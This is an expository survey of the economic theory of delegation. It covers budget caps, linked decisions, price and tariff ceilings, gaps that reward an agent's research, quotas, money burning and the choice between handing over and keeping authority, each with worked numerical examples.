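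Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, showed that when the two parties disagree enough, communication helps the decision maker and harms the informed party, whether or not the decision maker can commit. Earlier work had suggested that both would welcome communication. Melumad and Shibano offer their result as a possible reason why the law sometimes limits the information that decision makers may demand, and why people try to avoid being consulted.

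### Several decisions at once

A principal often delegates more than one decision to the same agent. Suppose the manager sets one budget for machines and another for staff. The two states are independent and uniform, and she wants each budget to be b higher than head office does. If b is 1/2 or more, separate caps are useless, so head office would set both budgets at 1/2 and lose 1/12 on each, or 0.167 in total.

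Head office can do better by fixing the total at 1 and letting her divide it. Because her preferred budgets both exceed head office's by the same amount b, she divides the total as head office would, setting the difference between the budgets at θ₁ − θ₂. Each budget now misses its target by 1/2 − (θ₁ + θ₂)/2, and the combined loss is 1/12, half of what it was. This loss doesn't depend on b, so head office doesn't need to know b, provided it is the same for both budgets.

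*Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* shows that fixing the sum in this way is the principal's best option when b is at least 1/2. When b is smaller, the best permitted set has a curved edge: the manager may set one budget higher if she sets the other lower, at a rate of exchange that varies along the edge. At b = 0.25, two separate caps of 0.75 and a fixed total of 1 both produce a combined loss of 1/12, but neither is the best set. Linking also helps more as the number of decisions grows. Kleiner reports Frankel's result that, with suitable limits on a combination of many independent decisions, the principal's loss per decision approaches zero.

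For some preferences, no deterministic limit is optimal. Suppose the principal and agent agree about staff but not about machines, and the principal cares little about staff. Kleiner proves that every optimal rule then involves lotteries. Putting the staff budget at risk gives the agent a reason to be moderate about machines and does the principal little harm.

### A price cap for a monopolist

Regulators of monopolies face a similar problem. Only the firm knows its costs, and it wants a higher price than is good for society. In 1982 Baron and Myerson worked out the best policy for a regulator who can pay or tax the firm. Alonso and Matouschek studied the case without these transfers, in which the regulator can only choose which prices to allow.

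Suppose customers buy 1 − p units at price p, and each unit costs θ to make, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4. Total surplus (the customers' gain plus the firm's profit) is highest when p = θ, and any other price reduces it by (p − θ)²/2. The firm's profit is highest at p = (1 + θ)/2. Both sides have quadratic payoffs. The firm's bias is the gap between these two prices, (1 − θ)/2, which is at least 0.3.

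The regulator's best policy is a price cap of 0.2, the average cost. Even the lowest-cost firm would prefer to charge 0.5, so the cap always binds and acts as a fixed price. The cap raises average surplus from 0.245 without regulation to 0.320, close to the maximum of 0.327.

But half the time the firm's cost is above 0.2, and it loses money on every unit. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk point out that Alonso and Matouschek's solution allows these losses because it leaves out the firm's option to close. If the firm can close, it does so half the time under the cap of 0.2, and average surplus falls to 0.2, which is worse than no regulation. Raising the cap to 0.4 keeps the firm open whatever its cost and yields an average surplus of 0.3.

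Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk prove that a price cap is the best policy when demand is linear and the distribution of costs has a single peak, whether or not the firm can close. The cap is higher when the firm can close, so the threat of leaving gives it more freedom. If costs vary widely and are often high, the best cap can be above the price that a low-cost firm prefers, in which case that firm charges its preferred price.

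### Tariff ceilings in trade agreements

In a trade agreement, the principal is the group of governments that sign it, and each government is the agent when it later sets its own tariffs. It knows how much pressure it faces from domestic industry, but the others can't observe that pressure. Each government ignores part of the harm its tariffs do to foreign exporters, so it wants higher tariffs than the group would choose. Amador and Bagwell applied delegation theory to this case.

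A simplified version has the same form as the budget problem. Suppose a tariff of t per cent gives the importing country a political benefit of θt − t²/2, where θ is the domestic pressure, plus a further 4t taken from foreign exporters. The exporters' loss cancels the importer's extra gain, so the group's ideal tariff is θ, while the importing government's is θ + 4.

If θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20 when the governments sign, the best ceiling is 20 − 4 = 16 per cent. The average squared distance from the group's ideal is then 11.7, compared with 16 if governments set tariffs freely. Fixing every tariff at 10 per cent would raise the average to 33.3, much worse than having no agreement, because tariffs could not respond to domestic pressure.

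The ceiling binds only when θ is above 12, so a government would charge less than its permitted maximum 60% of the time. Many members of the World Trade Organization likewise charge less on a wide range of goods than the maximum rates they have promised, known as bound tariffs. An observer might conclude from this gap that the ceilings are too loose and should be lowered to the tariffs governments actually charge.

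Lowering the ceiling after a government has set a low tariff would be the same mistake as cutting the manager's budget after she has chosen it. A tariff of 10 per cent reveals that θ is 6, so exporters would like a new ceiling of 6. But if governments expected every low tariff to become their next ceiling, they would have reason to keep their tariffs high.

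## When the best limits are not a single cap

A tariff ceiling works because the government setting the tariff already knows how much pressure it is under. A manager often has to study her order book before she knows what her division needs. She may also learn in stages, face the same kind of decision many times, or have options that head office doesn't know about. Each of these changes to the standard model can make a different set of limits better than a single cap.

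### An agent who must work to learn

Ball and Gao analyse a manager who starts out knowing no more than head office but can do research that may reveal the state. Head office sees neither her effort nor whether the research succeeded. If it succeeds, she picks the best permitted budget for the true state, and if it fails, she picks the one that looks best on average. Her return from learning, Δ, is the difference between her expected payoffs in these two cases, and she works harder when Δ is larger.

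With b = 0.1 and a cap of 0.9, an uninformed manager chooses 0.6, her favourite budget for the average state. Her expected loss is 0.083, compared with 0.003 if she knows the state, so Δ is 0.081. Suppose head office also bans every budget strictly between 0.5 and 0.7. The uninformed manager's favourite budget is equally far from both ends of the gap. If she takes the lower end (the model breaks ties in the principal's favour), her expected loss rises by 0.1², or 0.01. An informed manager seldom wants a budget in the gap, so the ban raises her expected loss by only 0.2³/12, or 0.0007. Δ rises to 0.090, which gives the manager more reason to do the research. The ban also makes her choose 0.5 when she is uninformed, as head office would.

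Ball and Gao call a permitted set *hollow* if it has a gap around the agent's favourite uninformed choice. In the uniform-quadratic example, a hollow set is best whenever b is at most 1/4, however costly research is. At these biases the manager's favourite uninformed choice, 1/2 + b, is within the usual cap of 1 − b, so without a gap she could always choose it. Head office should also set the cap a little above 1 − b, because a small increase from there barely lowers its payoff and gives the manager more to gain from learning that the state is high.

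The gap has two benefits, and earlier models included only one at a time. In a 2018 model by Semenov, the agent has a fixed chance of being informed, regardless of effort, but a gap is still useful because it makes her uninformed choice less biased. In a 2005 model by Szalay, the agent is unbiased, and the gap only makes being uninformed unpleasant.

When the agent is unbiased, however, a gap hurts the principal as much as the agent, because they agree on the best uninformed choice. Ball and Gao show that the principal can therefore do better with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased one. Suppose a manager has b = 0.04, so her favourite uninformed budget is 0.54, and head office bans everything between 0.42 and 0.66. If she learns nothing, she takes 0.42. This is 0.12 from her favourite but only 0.08 from head office's, so the punishment is a loss of 0.0144 for her and 0.0064 for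 head office.

To see the overall effect, suppose that she learns the state with probability 1 − exp(−Δ/κ), where κ measures how costly research is. This follows from a cost function that Szalay used and Ball and Gao adopt. With κ = 0.08, the results are:

| Manager's bias | Limits | Chance that she learns the state | Head office's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 65% | 0.0294 |
| 0.04 | cap 0.96, nothing between 0.42 and 0.66 | 70% | 0.0288 |
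| 0.10 | cap 0.90 | 64% | 0.0396 |
| 0.10 | cap 0.90, nothing between 0.50 and 0.70 | 68% | 0.0334 |

At this cost, a gap would make almost no difference with the unbiased manager, so 0.0294 is about the best head office can do with her. The slightly biased manager improves on that by 2%. Ball and Gao calculate that the ideal bias is about 0.036 when κ is 0.08 and never exceeds about 0.045. They suggest that a politician might benefit from choosing a policy adviser whose politics differ from her own. But the gain is so small, and the range of helpful biases so narrow, that a politician who can only roughly judge an adviser's leanings should still look for someone who agrees with her. The table shows a larger gain from changing the limits themselves, since the gap reduces the loss by 16% at b = 0.1.

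A hollow set is also harder to commit to than a cap. When the manager with b = 0.04 picks 0.42, there is a nearly 80% chance that she learned nothing. If so, both she and head office would prefer something close to 0.5, and her research is already over. Neither would object to making an exception, whereas under a cap the manager would object when head office wanted to overrule her. But if she expected the exception, she would have less reason to do the research.

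For biases above 1/4, the best set may again be a plain interval, with a cap somewhere between 1/2 and 1/2 + b. This cap already excludes the manager's favourite uninformed choice, so no gap is needed to exclude it. Ball and Gao also find cases, with b above 0.29 and very costly research, where the best set is an interval plus one isolated budget that both parties consider too high in every state. The manager chooses that budget only if she has learned that the state is so high that the interval is even worse for her. Including it therefore slightly raises her return from learning without changing what she does if she stays uninformed, and in their example the increase is just enough to get her to do the research.

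### An agent who learns in stages

A manager may know in advance how much she will learn. One who reads market reports well expects to know the right budget by the time she has to choose it, while one who reads them badly expects to be guessing. Head office can't tell them apart, but it can offer a menu of several sets of permitted budgets. Each manager picks a set before the reports arrive, then picks a budget from that set afterward. Kováč and Krähmer prove that any rule head office could use here is equivalent to such a menu.

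Sets with gaps help separate the two managers, because a gap does less harm to a manager who will know which side of it she wants. Suppose b = 0.1, and head office offers a choice between a fixed budget of 0.5 and a pair of budgets, 0.35 and 0.85. A manager who will learn the state expects to lose 0.093 with the fixed budget and 0.021 with the pair, so she takes the pair. A manager who will learn nothing wants 0.6, so she takes the fixed budget, which is 0.1 away, over the pair, whose budgets are both 0.25 away.

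Separating the managers does not by itself help head office. In this example, head office does better by putting all three budgets in one set. The uninformed manager still takes 0.5, and the informed one gains a middle option, which reduces head office's loss when dealing with her from 0.031 to 0.024. A manager who will never learn anything takes the same budget whatever happens, so head office can add that budget to the other manager's set.

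A menu helps more when both managers will learn something but one will learn more than the other. With a single set, both managers can choose any budget in it after they get their news, so each must be content with her choice whatever she learns. With a menu, the manager who will learn less has to pick a set before her news arrives, so she only has to expect the other set to be worse for her on average. This gives head office room to make one set tighter in some places and looser in others.

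Even so, a menu often adds nothing. Ball and Gao describe a version of Kováč and Krähmer's model in which the agent starts with a private hint that takes one of two values and later learns the state exactly. If her bias is small enough, no menu does better than a single interval. When a menu is strictly better, at least one of its sets has a gap.

Head office might also use a menu because it doesn't know the manager's bias. Noam Tanner found that the value of a menu then depends on how concave the preferences are, which here means how steeply the harm grows with the size of a miss. If large misses are not much worse per unit than small ones, head office gains from offering a choice between an interval and a set that allows extremes but bans the middle. The gap in the second set does little harm in that case, because it spreads choices out without changing their average.

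### Costs that nobody collects

Head office can partly replace payments with paperwork, because it can require paperwork for some budgets and not others. Economists call this *money burning*, because the paperwork takes up the agent's time without transferring anything to anyone else.

In the budget example, head office can use paperwork to soften its cap. Suppose b = 0.1 and head office allows budgets up to 0.9 freely, but requires paperwork for higher ones that bothers the manager as much as a loss of 0.2 for each unit above 0.9. This affects her choice in the same way as the charge of 2b per unit in the discussion of transfers, so in states above 0.9 she picks the budget head office would want. A manager who needs 0.95 now gets 0.95 instead of 0.9. In that state, head office's loss falls from 0.0025 to zero, and hers falls from 0.0225 to 0.02, half of which is paperwork. Both are better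 off than under the cap in every state above 0.9, and nothing changes in the other states.

That calculation assumes that head office loses nothing when the manager wastes hours on paperwork. If she would otherwise have spent those hours on useful work for the company, head office loses that work. Over the states from 0.9 to 1, it then loses three times as much from the paperwork as it gains from better-fitting budgets, so the plain cap is better. For a more general setting, *Money burning in the theory of delegation* (Amador and Bagwell, 2020) gives conditions under which the best contract includes some waste.

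Head office may also bear the cost of the paperwork through her salary, because it must pay her more to take a job full of forms. If it imposed the paperwork on every unit of budget, starting from zero, she would always choose head office's ideal, but head office would have to compensate her for an average burden of 0.1. Compared with the cap of 0.9, this would be worthwhile only if head office minded missing its ideal at least 12 times as much as she minded missing hers.

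Ambrus and Egorov (2017), in *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives*, find more generally that wasteful requirements are more likely when the principal is more sensitive to the decision than the agent is. They note that this fits the common impression that large organisations are more bureaucratic. They also find that a higher minimum wage can lead to more red tape. If the law prevents an employer from lowering the salary to the level at which the worker would just accept the job, the employer can impose more tedium before the worker leaves. The worker ends up no better off, because the extra paperwork offsets the benefit of the extra pay.

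### Many similar decisions

A principal that faces the same kind of decision many times can limit how often the agent chooses each option. Suppose a manager reports on machines that need either a full refit or a basic one. Each machine independently has an even chance of needing the full refit. Head office wants each machine to get the refit it needs. The manager would like a full refit for every machine, but she benefits more from a full refit when the machine needs one.

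If head office believes her reports, she asks for a full refit every time, and half the decisions are wrong. Suppose instead that head office groups the machines in pairs and allows exactly one full refit per pair. She can no longer exaggerate about both, so she gives the full refit to the machine that needs it more. Both decisions are correct when the machines' needs differ. Half the time, both machines need the same refit and one of the two decisions is wrong, so a quarter of all decisions are wrong.

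The quota works better for larger batches, because the share of machines that need a full refit varies less. With n machines and a quota of n/2 full refits, the number of mistakes is the difference between n/2 and the number of machines that need a full refit. On average, 19% of decisions are wrong with 4 machines, 12% with 10 and 4% with 100. With only two kinds of refit, these figures are the same if the machines come up one at a time. The manager then reports truthfully until one of her two allowances runs out, so all the mistakes come after that point.

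Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved a much more general version, which also covers decisions involving several people with private preferences. Each person must report each type of preference as often as the known distribution predicts. She does best by being as truthful as this constraint allows, and as the number of independent problems grows, the losses due to private information become negligible. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, later corrected the paper's definition of approximate truthfulness, which had been too strict. The theorem still holds, and the share of false reports still goes to zero.

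One advantage of quotas over caps is that head office needs to know how often machines need a full refit, but not how strongly the manager favours full refits. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel 2014) extends this idea to a principal who is uncertain about the agent's preferences and wants the rule that does best against the worst type of agent. The best rules make every type of agent behave as if she shared the principal's preferences. Depending on the setting, the principal may have the agent rank the cases, give her a total budget to divide, or give her a quota for each option as the decisions arrive.

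The second advantage is that head office may have little reason to break its word. When machines come in pairs, one that the manager picks for a full refit needs it three times out of four, while one that she passes over needs it only one time in four. Head office therefore does best by following her choice. With a single capped budget of the kind discussed earlier, head office wanted to overrule her in 80% of states.

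Fixing the total, as in the earlier example of machines and staff, also works better with more budgets. With n budgets and a total of n/2, the loss per budget is 1/(12n) if the manager's bias is the same for each. At b = 0.1, this loss is lower than under a separate cap on each budget once there are at least ten budgets. Frankel (2016), in *Delegating Multiple Decisions*, shows that when biases are constant, the best rule may be exactly a ceiling on the weighted average of the actions.

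All this depends heavily on the decisions being independent. If the right budgets tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the loss per budget under a fixed total becomes

[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]/12,

which approaches ρ/12 as n grows. A correlation of just 0.1 therefore keeps the loss above 0.0083 however many budgets there are, which cancels nearly all of the advantage over separate caps at b = 0.1. In a boom every division needs more, and a fixed total cannot respond. A quota also does lasting damage if it is set at the wrong level. If 60% of machines need a full refit and the quota allows 50%, at least a tenth of decisions will be wrong on average, even in very large batches.

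Quotas also rely on the principal and agent agreeing about which cases are the most deserving. A hiring manager might instead prefer applicants who went to her own university, and requiring her to hire 50 people out of 200 would not stop her from favoring them. Frankel (2021), in *Selecting Applicants*, considers a firm that sees each applicant's test result and relies on a manager for softer information, such as her impression from an interview. The firm cannot check that impression, but it can fix the total number of hires and limit the share of applicants she accepts at each test result. Under some conditions, it needs only one rule, which lets her hire any group of the required size whose average test score is high enough.

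Suppose the required average is 60. If the manager wants to hire someone who scored 40, she must also hire someone who scored 80, or two people who scored 70. She can do this for a candidate who was outstanding in the interview, but each exception leaves less room for others. A minimum score of 60 for each applicant would rule out that candidate and would do nothing to limit favouritism among those who passed.

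Governments face a similar difficulty when they try to prevent hiring discrimination. *A Delegation Approach to Regulating Hiring Discrimination* (Martellini and Menzio, 2023) models a firm that is biased against one demographic group and repeatedly chooses among applicants who differ in how well they suit the firm. A regulator who could not observe that fit would find it hard to tell from one rejection whether the applicant was unsuitable or the firm was prejudiced, so it makes sense to regulate the firm's hiring over time instead of judging each choice separately.

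### Options the principal cannot see

So far the principal has known the agent's options but not the state. In many organisations it doesn't know the options either. When a manager proposes a project, head office can evaluate it well enough but can't tell which other projects she considered and dropped. Armstrong and Vickers (2010) studied this problem in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*. The principal announces in advance which kinds of project it will accept, and the agent picks her favourite from the acceptable projects available to her.

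If the manager may have several projects, head office should reject some that are only slightly better for it than doing nothing. It loses almost nothing by rejecting one of these, and the manager may then propose another that is worth much more to head office.

A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Let each project's value to head office be equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, and let the manager's own benefit be always positive but unrelated to that value. Head office accepts projects worth at least r. A project fails this test with probability s = (1 + r)/2, and the average value of those that pass is also (1 + r)/2. If the manager has n projects, at least one passes with probability 1 − sⁿ, so head office's expected gain is

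s(1 − sⁿ),

which is largest when sⁿ = 1/(n + 1).

| Projects the manager has | Best minimum value r | Gain with that minimum | Gain from accepting anything above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

The higher standard raises the gain by less than 3% with two projects, but by more than 40% with ten. Head office has to guess how many projects she has, and a standard that is too strict can lower its expected gain. If it demands 0.57 and she has only one project, its expected gain is 0.17 instead of 0.25.

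Head office can do better still if it also knows how much each project benefits the manager. If she proposes a project that she likes only a little, she has nothing better for herself, so rejecting it seldom leads to another proposal. But she will propose a project that she likes very much over almost anything else she has, including projects that head office would prefer. Head office should therefore set a higher standard for the projects she likes most. Similarly, a competition authority sees the merger that a firm proposes, but not the less profitable ones that might have been better for consumers, so it may be right to block a very profitable merger that would benefit consumers slightly.

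Armstrong and Vickers also consider an agent who can find more projects by working harder. As with the manager's research, strict limits can then hurt head office, because she has less reason to look for projects if it is likely to reject the ones she wants. Head office should relax its standard to encourage her, possibly enough to accept some projects that are slightly bad for it.

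## Handing over the decision, or committing only in part

Standards, quotas and gaps work only if head office still applies them when an exception is tempting, and many principals cannot promise that. If head office breaks a detailed rule, for instance, the manager may be unable to prove to a court what she reported. But head office can often commit to who decides. Aghion and Tirole (1997) point out in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* that a contract, a corporate charter or the ownership of an asset can give someone the right to decide. Suppose head office can only keep the decision or give it away entirely.

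### The case for full handover

Dessein (2000), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, studies delegation as an alternative to communication. In the uniform-quadratic example the comparison is short. An agent who can choose freely takes θ + b in every state, so the principal loses b². With N intervals, cheap talk loses

1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3.

If the agent conveys any information, N is at least 2, so (N²−1)/3 is at least 1 and the second term alone is at least b². Full handover therefore beats cheap talk whenever cheap talk is informative.

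When b is 0.25 or more, the agent can convey nothing, and a principal that keeps the decision loses 1/12. Handing over the decision loses b², so it is still better until b reaches 0.289, where b² equals 1/12. Beyond that point, the principal should ignore the agent and choose 1/2.

This last limit holds for any distribution of the state. A principal that acts alone has an expected loss equal to the variance of the state, while handing over to an agent with a constant bias gives a loss equal to the square of the bias. Handing over is therefore better if the bias is smaller than the standard deviation. For example, if the right budget is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 million, head office does better to let the manager decide if she would overspend by less than about 29 million.

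| Arrangement | Loss at b = 0.1 | Loss at b = 0.25 | Loss at b = 0.3 | What the principal must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | Know the average state |
| Cheap talk | 0.0308 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | Know b and share an understanding of the agent's words; no promise needed |
| Full handover | 0.0100 | 0.0625 | 0.0900 | Leave the decision with the agent, even when her choice is visibly too high |
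| Best cap | 0.0087 | 0.0417 | 0.0540 | Know b roughly, enforce the limit, refuse exceptions, and leave every choice below the limit alone |

At b = 0.1, handing over the decision removes 88% of the loss from acting alone, and a cap removes 90%. A principal that can choose who decides but can't set a cap therefore loses little when the bias is small. At b = 0.3 it loses a lot, because only the cap still helps.

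Handing over the decision is better when the bias is small, because a small bias harms advice much more than it harms decisions. A manager with b = 0.01 who controls the budget overspends by 0.01. If she can only advise, she conveys a rough range, and head office's loss is 33 times as large as when she controls the budget.

Handover even beats the best mediator, who loses b(1−b)/3, as long as b is below 1/4. Above that the mediator does better.

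### When listening is better

Head offices keep many decisions that this comparison implies they should delegate. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, note that Dessein's result can fail if the agent's bias depends on her private information, if she is only partly informed, or if the principal has its own information.

The earlier manager, who wants a budget between 0.45 and 0.55 in every state, is an example of the first case. She wants a larger budget than head office does when the division needs little, and a smaller one when it needs a lot. Head office loses 0.068 if she controls the budget, compared with 0.021 if it keeps the decision and listens to her advice.

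For the third case, suppose the right budget is θ plus an adjustment that only head office knows, perhaps because it depends on the company's borrowing costs. The adjustment averages zero and has variance v. If head office keeps the decision, it can add the adjustment itself, and its loss from cheap talk is unchanged. If it hands over the decision, its loss rises to b² + v. With b = 0.1, keeping the decision is better once v exceeds 0.021, which is a standard deviation of about 0.14. Head office could tell the manager the adjustment, but it would then be the biased adviser, and she would suspect it of understating the figure to hold down her spending.

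Dessein also considers handing the decision to an intermediary whose preferences lie between the principal's and the agent's, which sometimes leaves the principal better off. Suppose the manager's bias is b = 0.3, so that full handover is worse for head office than deciding without advice. Head office instead gives the decision to a regional director who wants a budget 0.15 higher than head office does. The manager's bias relative to him is only 0.15, so she can credibly tell him whether the right budget is above 0.2. He sets 0.25 or 0.75, and head office loses 0.066, compared with 0.083 if it decided without advice. With b = 0.1, no intermediary improves on handing the decision straight to the manager. Keeping a veto over the agent's choice is also usually worse for the principal than full handover, unless the conflict is extreme.

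*Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* studies a minister who keeps the decision and hears from a junior official only through a senior official with the opposite bias. The senior official filters the junior's reports to serve his own interests, but the filtering, like the mediator's noise, makes the junior more willing to tell the truth. For some conflicts of interest, the minister then does better by listening than by handing over the decision.

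### Formal and real authority

The right to decide may not bring control over the decision. Aghion and Tirole call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over the decision *real authority*. A head office that knows nothing about a manager's proposal will usually approve it, because an alternative it picked instead could be much worse. The manager then has real authority, although head office could overrule her at any time.

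Deimen and Szalay describe an extreme case in which one division gathers information and advises another. The informed division honestly reports its conclusions but not the observations behind them, and the other division takes the advice at face value. The decision is the one the informed division prefers, whichever division has formal authority.

Formal authority still affects how hard the agent works. In Aghion and Tirole's model, nobody knows at first which projects are good, and each party can put effort into finding out. Some projects are so bad that neither party would risk picking a project at random. If head office has formal authority and learns which project is best for it, it chooses that project whatever the manager proposes. The more likely head office is to be informed, the less the manager expects to gain from her own research.

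A simplified version shows the trade-off. Each party's favourite project is worth 1 to that party. The two favourites have a 60% chance of being the same project; otherwise, each party's favourite is worth nothing to the other. The manager can identify the good projects for certain by doing research that reduces her payoff by 0.55. Head office has a chance p of learning about them anyway.

If head office keeps formal authority, research gets the manager her favourite only when head office is uninformed, so research is worth 1 − p to her. If she has formal authority, she always gets her favourite when she does research. Without research, she would take head office's suggestion when it had one, which is worth 0.6p to her on average, so research adds 1 − 0.6p.

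| Who decides | Chance that head office is informed | Manager's gain from research | Does she do it? | Head office's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head office | 50% | 0.50 | No | 0.50 |
| Manager | 50% | 0.70 | Yes | 0.60 |
| Head office | 40% | 0.60 | Yes | 0.76 |

With p at 50%, head office gains by giving up a decision it would often have made well, but it gains more by keeping the decision and knowing less about it. Aghion and Tirole therefore argue that, in a sense, the best organisations are always overloaded. A boss who supervises many people has little time to investigate each proposal, so subordinates can expect their work to influence the decision.

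Handing over the decision helps head office here only because fear of being overruled would otherwise stop the manager from doing the research. If research cost her 0.45, she would do it under any of these arrangements. At p = 50%, head office would then gain 0.80 by keeping the decision and 0.60 by handing it over. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a principal should keep decisions on matters it already knows very well, since it has little need for the agent's initiative there.

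Handing over the decision can also reduce the manager's effort. Suppose she has a pet project that she knows is worth 0.65 to her and is bad for head office. With full control she can choose it without doing any research, so research would gain her only 0.35 more, and she doesn't do it. Aghion and Tirole propose ruling out the pet project in advance, so that she chooses from a permitted set instead of having full control.

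The agent's willingness to share what she knows also depends on who has formal authority. A manager with the final say loses nothing if head office is better informed, and it may make a good suggestion when she has none. A manager who can be overruled will help head office investigate only if the chance that its favourite suits her is greater than the chance that she will find her own favourite. Here the first chance is 60% and the second is 100%, so she keeps quiet.

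Aghion and Tirole add a reason for delegating that is unrelated to information. An agent will accept a lower wage if she controls the decisions that matter most to her. This favours delegating decisions that matter a lot to the agent and little to the principal. Companies often let divisions make their own decisions about manufacturing, purchasing and short-term investment, but keep control of advertising and union negotiations, which affect the whole firm.

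As a middle course, the principal can let the agent go ahead without approval but keep the power to stop her at some loss to itself. If that loss is greater than the gain from reversing a minor project but smaller than the gain from reversing a major one, the principal will intervene only in major cases. The loss therefore partly substitutes for a promise not to intervene in minor cases, and the agent keeps more of her initiative than she would if she needed prior approval.

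### Ruling out options without promising to follow advice

*Optimal Limited Authority for Principal* (Kolotilin, Li and Li, 2013) considers a principal that can credibly rule out some of its own actions but cannot promise how it will choose among the rest. In its example of university tenure, a university either promotes a lecturer permanently or dismisses her at the end of a probationary period. The university has ruled out compromises, such as a pay rise without tenure or another few years of probation, but it has not promised to follow the department's recommendation.

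This takes less commitment than a cap. An outsider can see from the final decision whether the university kept its word, without knowing what the department said or who made the choice.

In the budget example with b = 0.1, suppose head office rules out every budget except 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The manager recommends the one closest to her ideal. If she recommends 0.5, her ideal is between 0.4 and 0.6, so the right budget is between 0.3 and 0.5. Head office's best guess is 0.4, which it has ruled out. The nearest options, 0.3 and 0.5, are equally good, so it has no reason to overrule her. Head office's loss is 0.0113, compared with 0.0308 under cheap talk and 0.0100 under full handover.

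By the same reasoning, the interval of states in which the manager recommends a given option must be at least 2b wide, except for the lowest interval. She switches from one option to the next at the state where her ideal is midway between them, so the midpoint is b above that state. Head office will accept the higher option only if its best guess of the state, the middle of the interval in which she recommends that option, is at least as high as the midpoint. This condition is much easier to satisfy than the one for cheap talk, where each interval has to be 4b wider than the one below.

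Kolotilin and colleagues prove that the principal can improve on any informative cheap-talk equilibrium by ruling out options. Raising one of its actions slightly towards the agent's preference barely lowers the principal's payoff, because the original action was its best response. But the agent then reserves the action for slightly higher states, which makes her advice more useful.

Limited authority can also beat full handover when the bias is larger. At b = 0.25, head office should allow only two options, 0.3125 and 0.6875, for a loss of 0.048, compared with 0.0625 under handover. At b = 0.3, the best pair is 0.34 and 0.66, with a loss of 0.058. Both losses are only a little above those of the best cap.

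Head office can sometimes do better by allowing fewer budgets. When b = 0.15, it could allow four and still have no reason to overrule the manager, but they would have to be spaced so awkwardly that its loss would be at least 0.025. If it allows only 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, its loss is 0.023.

The ranking also depends on how much the principal minds large misses. If head office's loss is the size of the miss instead of its square, then at b = 0.1 its average loss is 0.09 with the five budgets and 0.10 with full handover. Kolotilin and colleagues show that limited authority beats full handover at every bias if the principal is close enough to risk-neutral, because the principal then cares less about occasional large errors and more about the agent's constant overspending.

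Concern for its reputation, which helps a principal keep to a cap, can also make it keep a promise to hand over the decision entirely. Alonso and Matouschek describe delegated rights inside a firm as "loaned, not owned", a phrase they take from earlier work, because owners can always take them back. In their model, head office meets a new manager each period, and everyone learns the state afterwards. If head office ever overrules a manager whose choice it had promised to accept, later managers trust it only as much as they would under cheap talk.

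With b = 0.1 and full handover, overruling the manager once gains head office 0.01, but each later decision then costs it 0.0208 more. If it values the next period at δ times the current one, it keeps its word when

0.0208 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.01,

or when δ is at least 0.32. With b = 0.01 a δ of about 0.03 is enough, because there is so little to gain from overruling her. A principal patient enough to sustain full handover can do better with some restriction, and Alonso and Matouschek find that complete delegation inside the firm is never optimal. Outsourcing the decision for good can be optimal only for a principal too impatient to keep its promises.

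### A rule that binds only some of the time

Even a fully binding rule may fail if the agent does not respond as the principal hopes. In *Adversarial Elicitation*, Iakovlev (2026) judges each rule by its guarantee, the principal's payoff in the worst equilibrium the rule allows.

His agent differs from the manager in the standard example, because her payoff depends only on the action. She wants the highest possible budget in every state. A cap is useless with her, since she would always take the maximum. Under any binding rule she sends whichever message gets her the most, so her reports can depend on the state only if several messages are equally good for her. But then she loses nothing by choosing among them at random. Full commitment therefore guarantees the principal nothing beyond what it could get with no advice. (This problem does not arise with the cap in the standard example, because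 there the agent's favourite action changes with the state and she strictly prefers to choose it.)

Iakovlev's solution is a rule that binds only with probability χ. Otherwise, the principal reads the message and does what it thinks best.

In his two-state example, the right budget is 0 in the low state and 1 in the high state, and the manager's payoff equals the budget she gets. The rule sets a budget of 0 if she reports "low" and 1 if she reports "high", and it binds with probability 1/2. Otherwise, head office sets a budget a(μ), where μ is the probability it gives to the high state after hearing her report. This budget rises with μ, from 0 at μ = 0 to 1 at μ = 1.

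If the manager uses both messages, they must be equally good for her:

½ × 0 + ½ × a(μ after "low") = ½ × 1 + ½ × a(μ after "high").

So a(μ after "low") must exceed a(μ after "high") by exactly 1. Since both lie between 0 and 1, the first must be 1 and the second 0. Head office must therefore be certain that the state is high when it hears "low", and certain that the state is low when it hears "high". The manager reveals the state completely by always reporting the opposite, an outcome that Iakovlev calls the Socrates effect.

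She would no longer choose her message at random. If her messages conveyed nothing, a head office with discretion would respond to both in the same way, but she would still do better under the rule by saying "high", so she would always say it.

The guarantee protects the principal from an agent who talks at random, but not from one who always gives the same answer. If every manager says "high" in both states, head office learns nothing, and nobody gains by switching to "low". Iakovlev excludes such equilibria by assumption, citing experimental evidence that people are averse to them, and acknowledges that his mechanisms cannot eliminate them. Yet the manager would prefer this equilibrium to the one that reveals the state. If the two states are equally likely and head office sets 1/2 when it learns nothing, always saying "high" gets her 0.75 on average, compared with 0.5 when the state is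 revealed. Iakovlev also assumes that if the principal receives an unexpected message and has discretion, it takes the action that is worst for the agent.

Head office can also get the information without benefiting from it. In the example, the rule binds half the time, and whenever it binds, it sets the wrong budget. With squared losses, head office loses 0.5 on average, twice what it would lose by always setting the budget at 1/2.

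Head office can reduce this loss by making the rule bind more often. The two budgets in the rule then need to differ by only (1 − χ)/χ, which is 0.11 when χ is 0.9. But with squared losses and equally likely states, the smallest possible loss is 1/(4χ), which is never below the 0.25 it would lose without advice. The manager must expect the same payoff from both messages. If she cares only about her average budget, a rule that almost always binds must give nearly the same average budget in both states, so head office learns the state but can do almost nothing with it.

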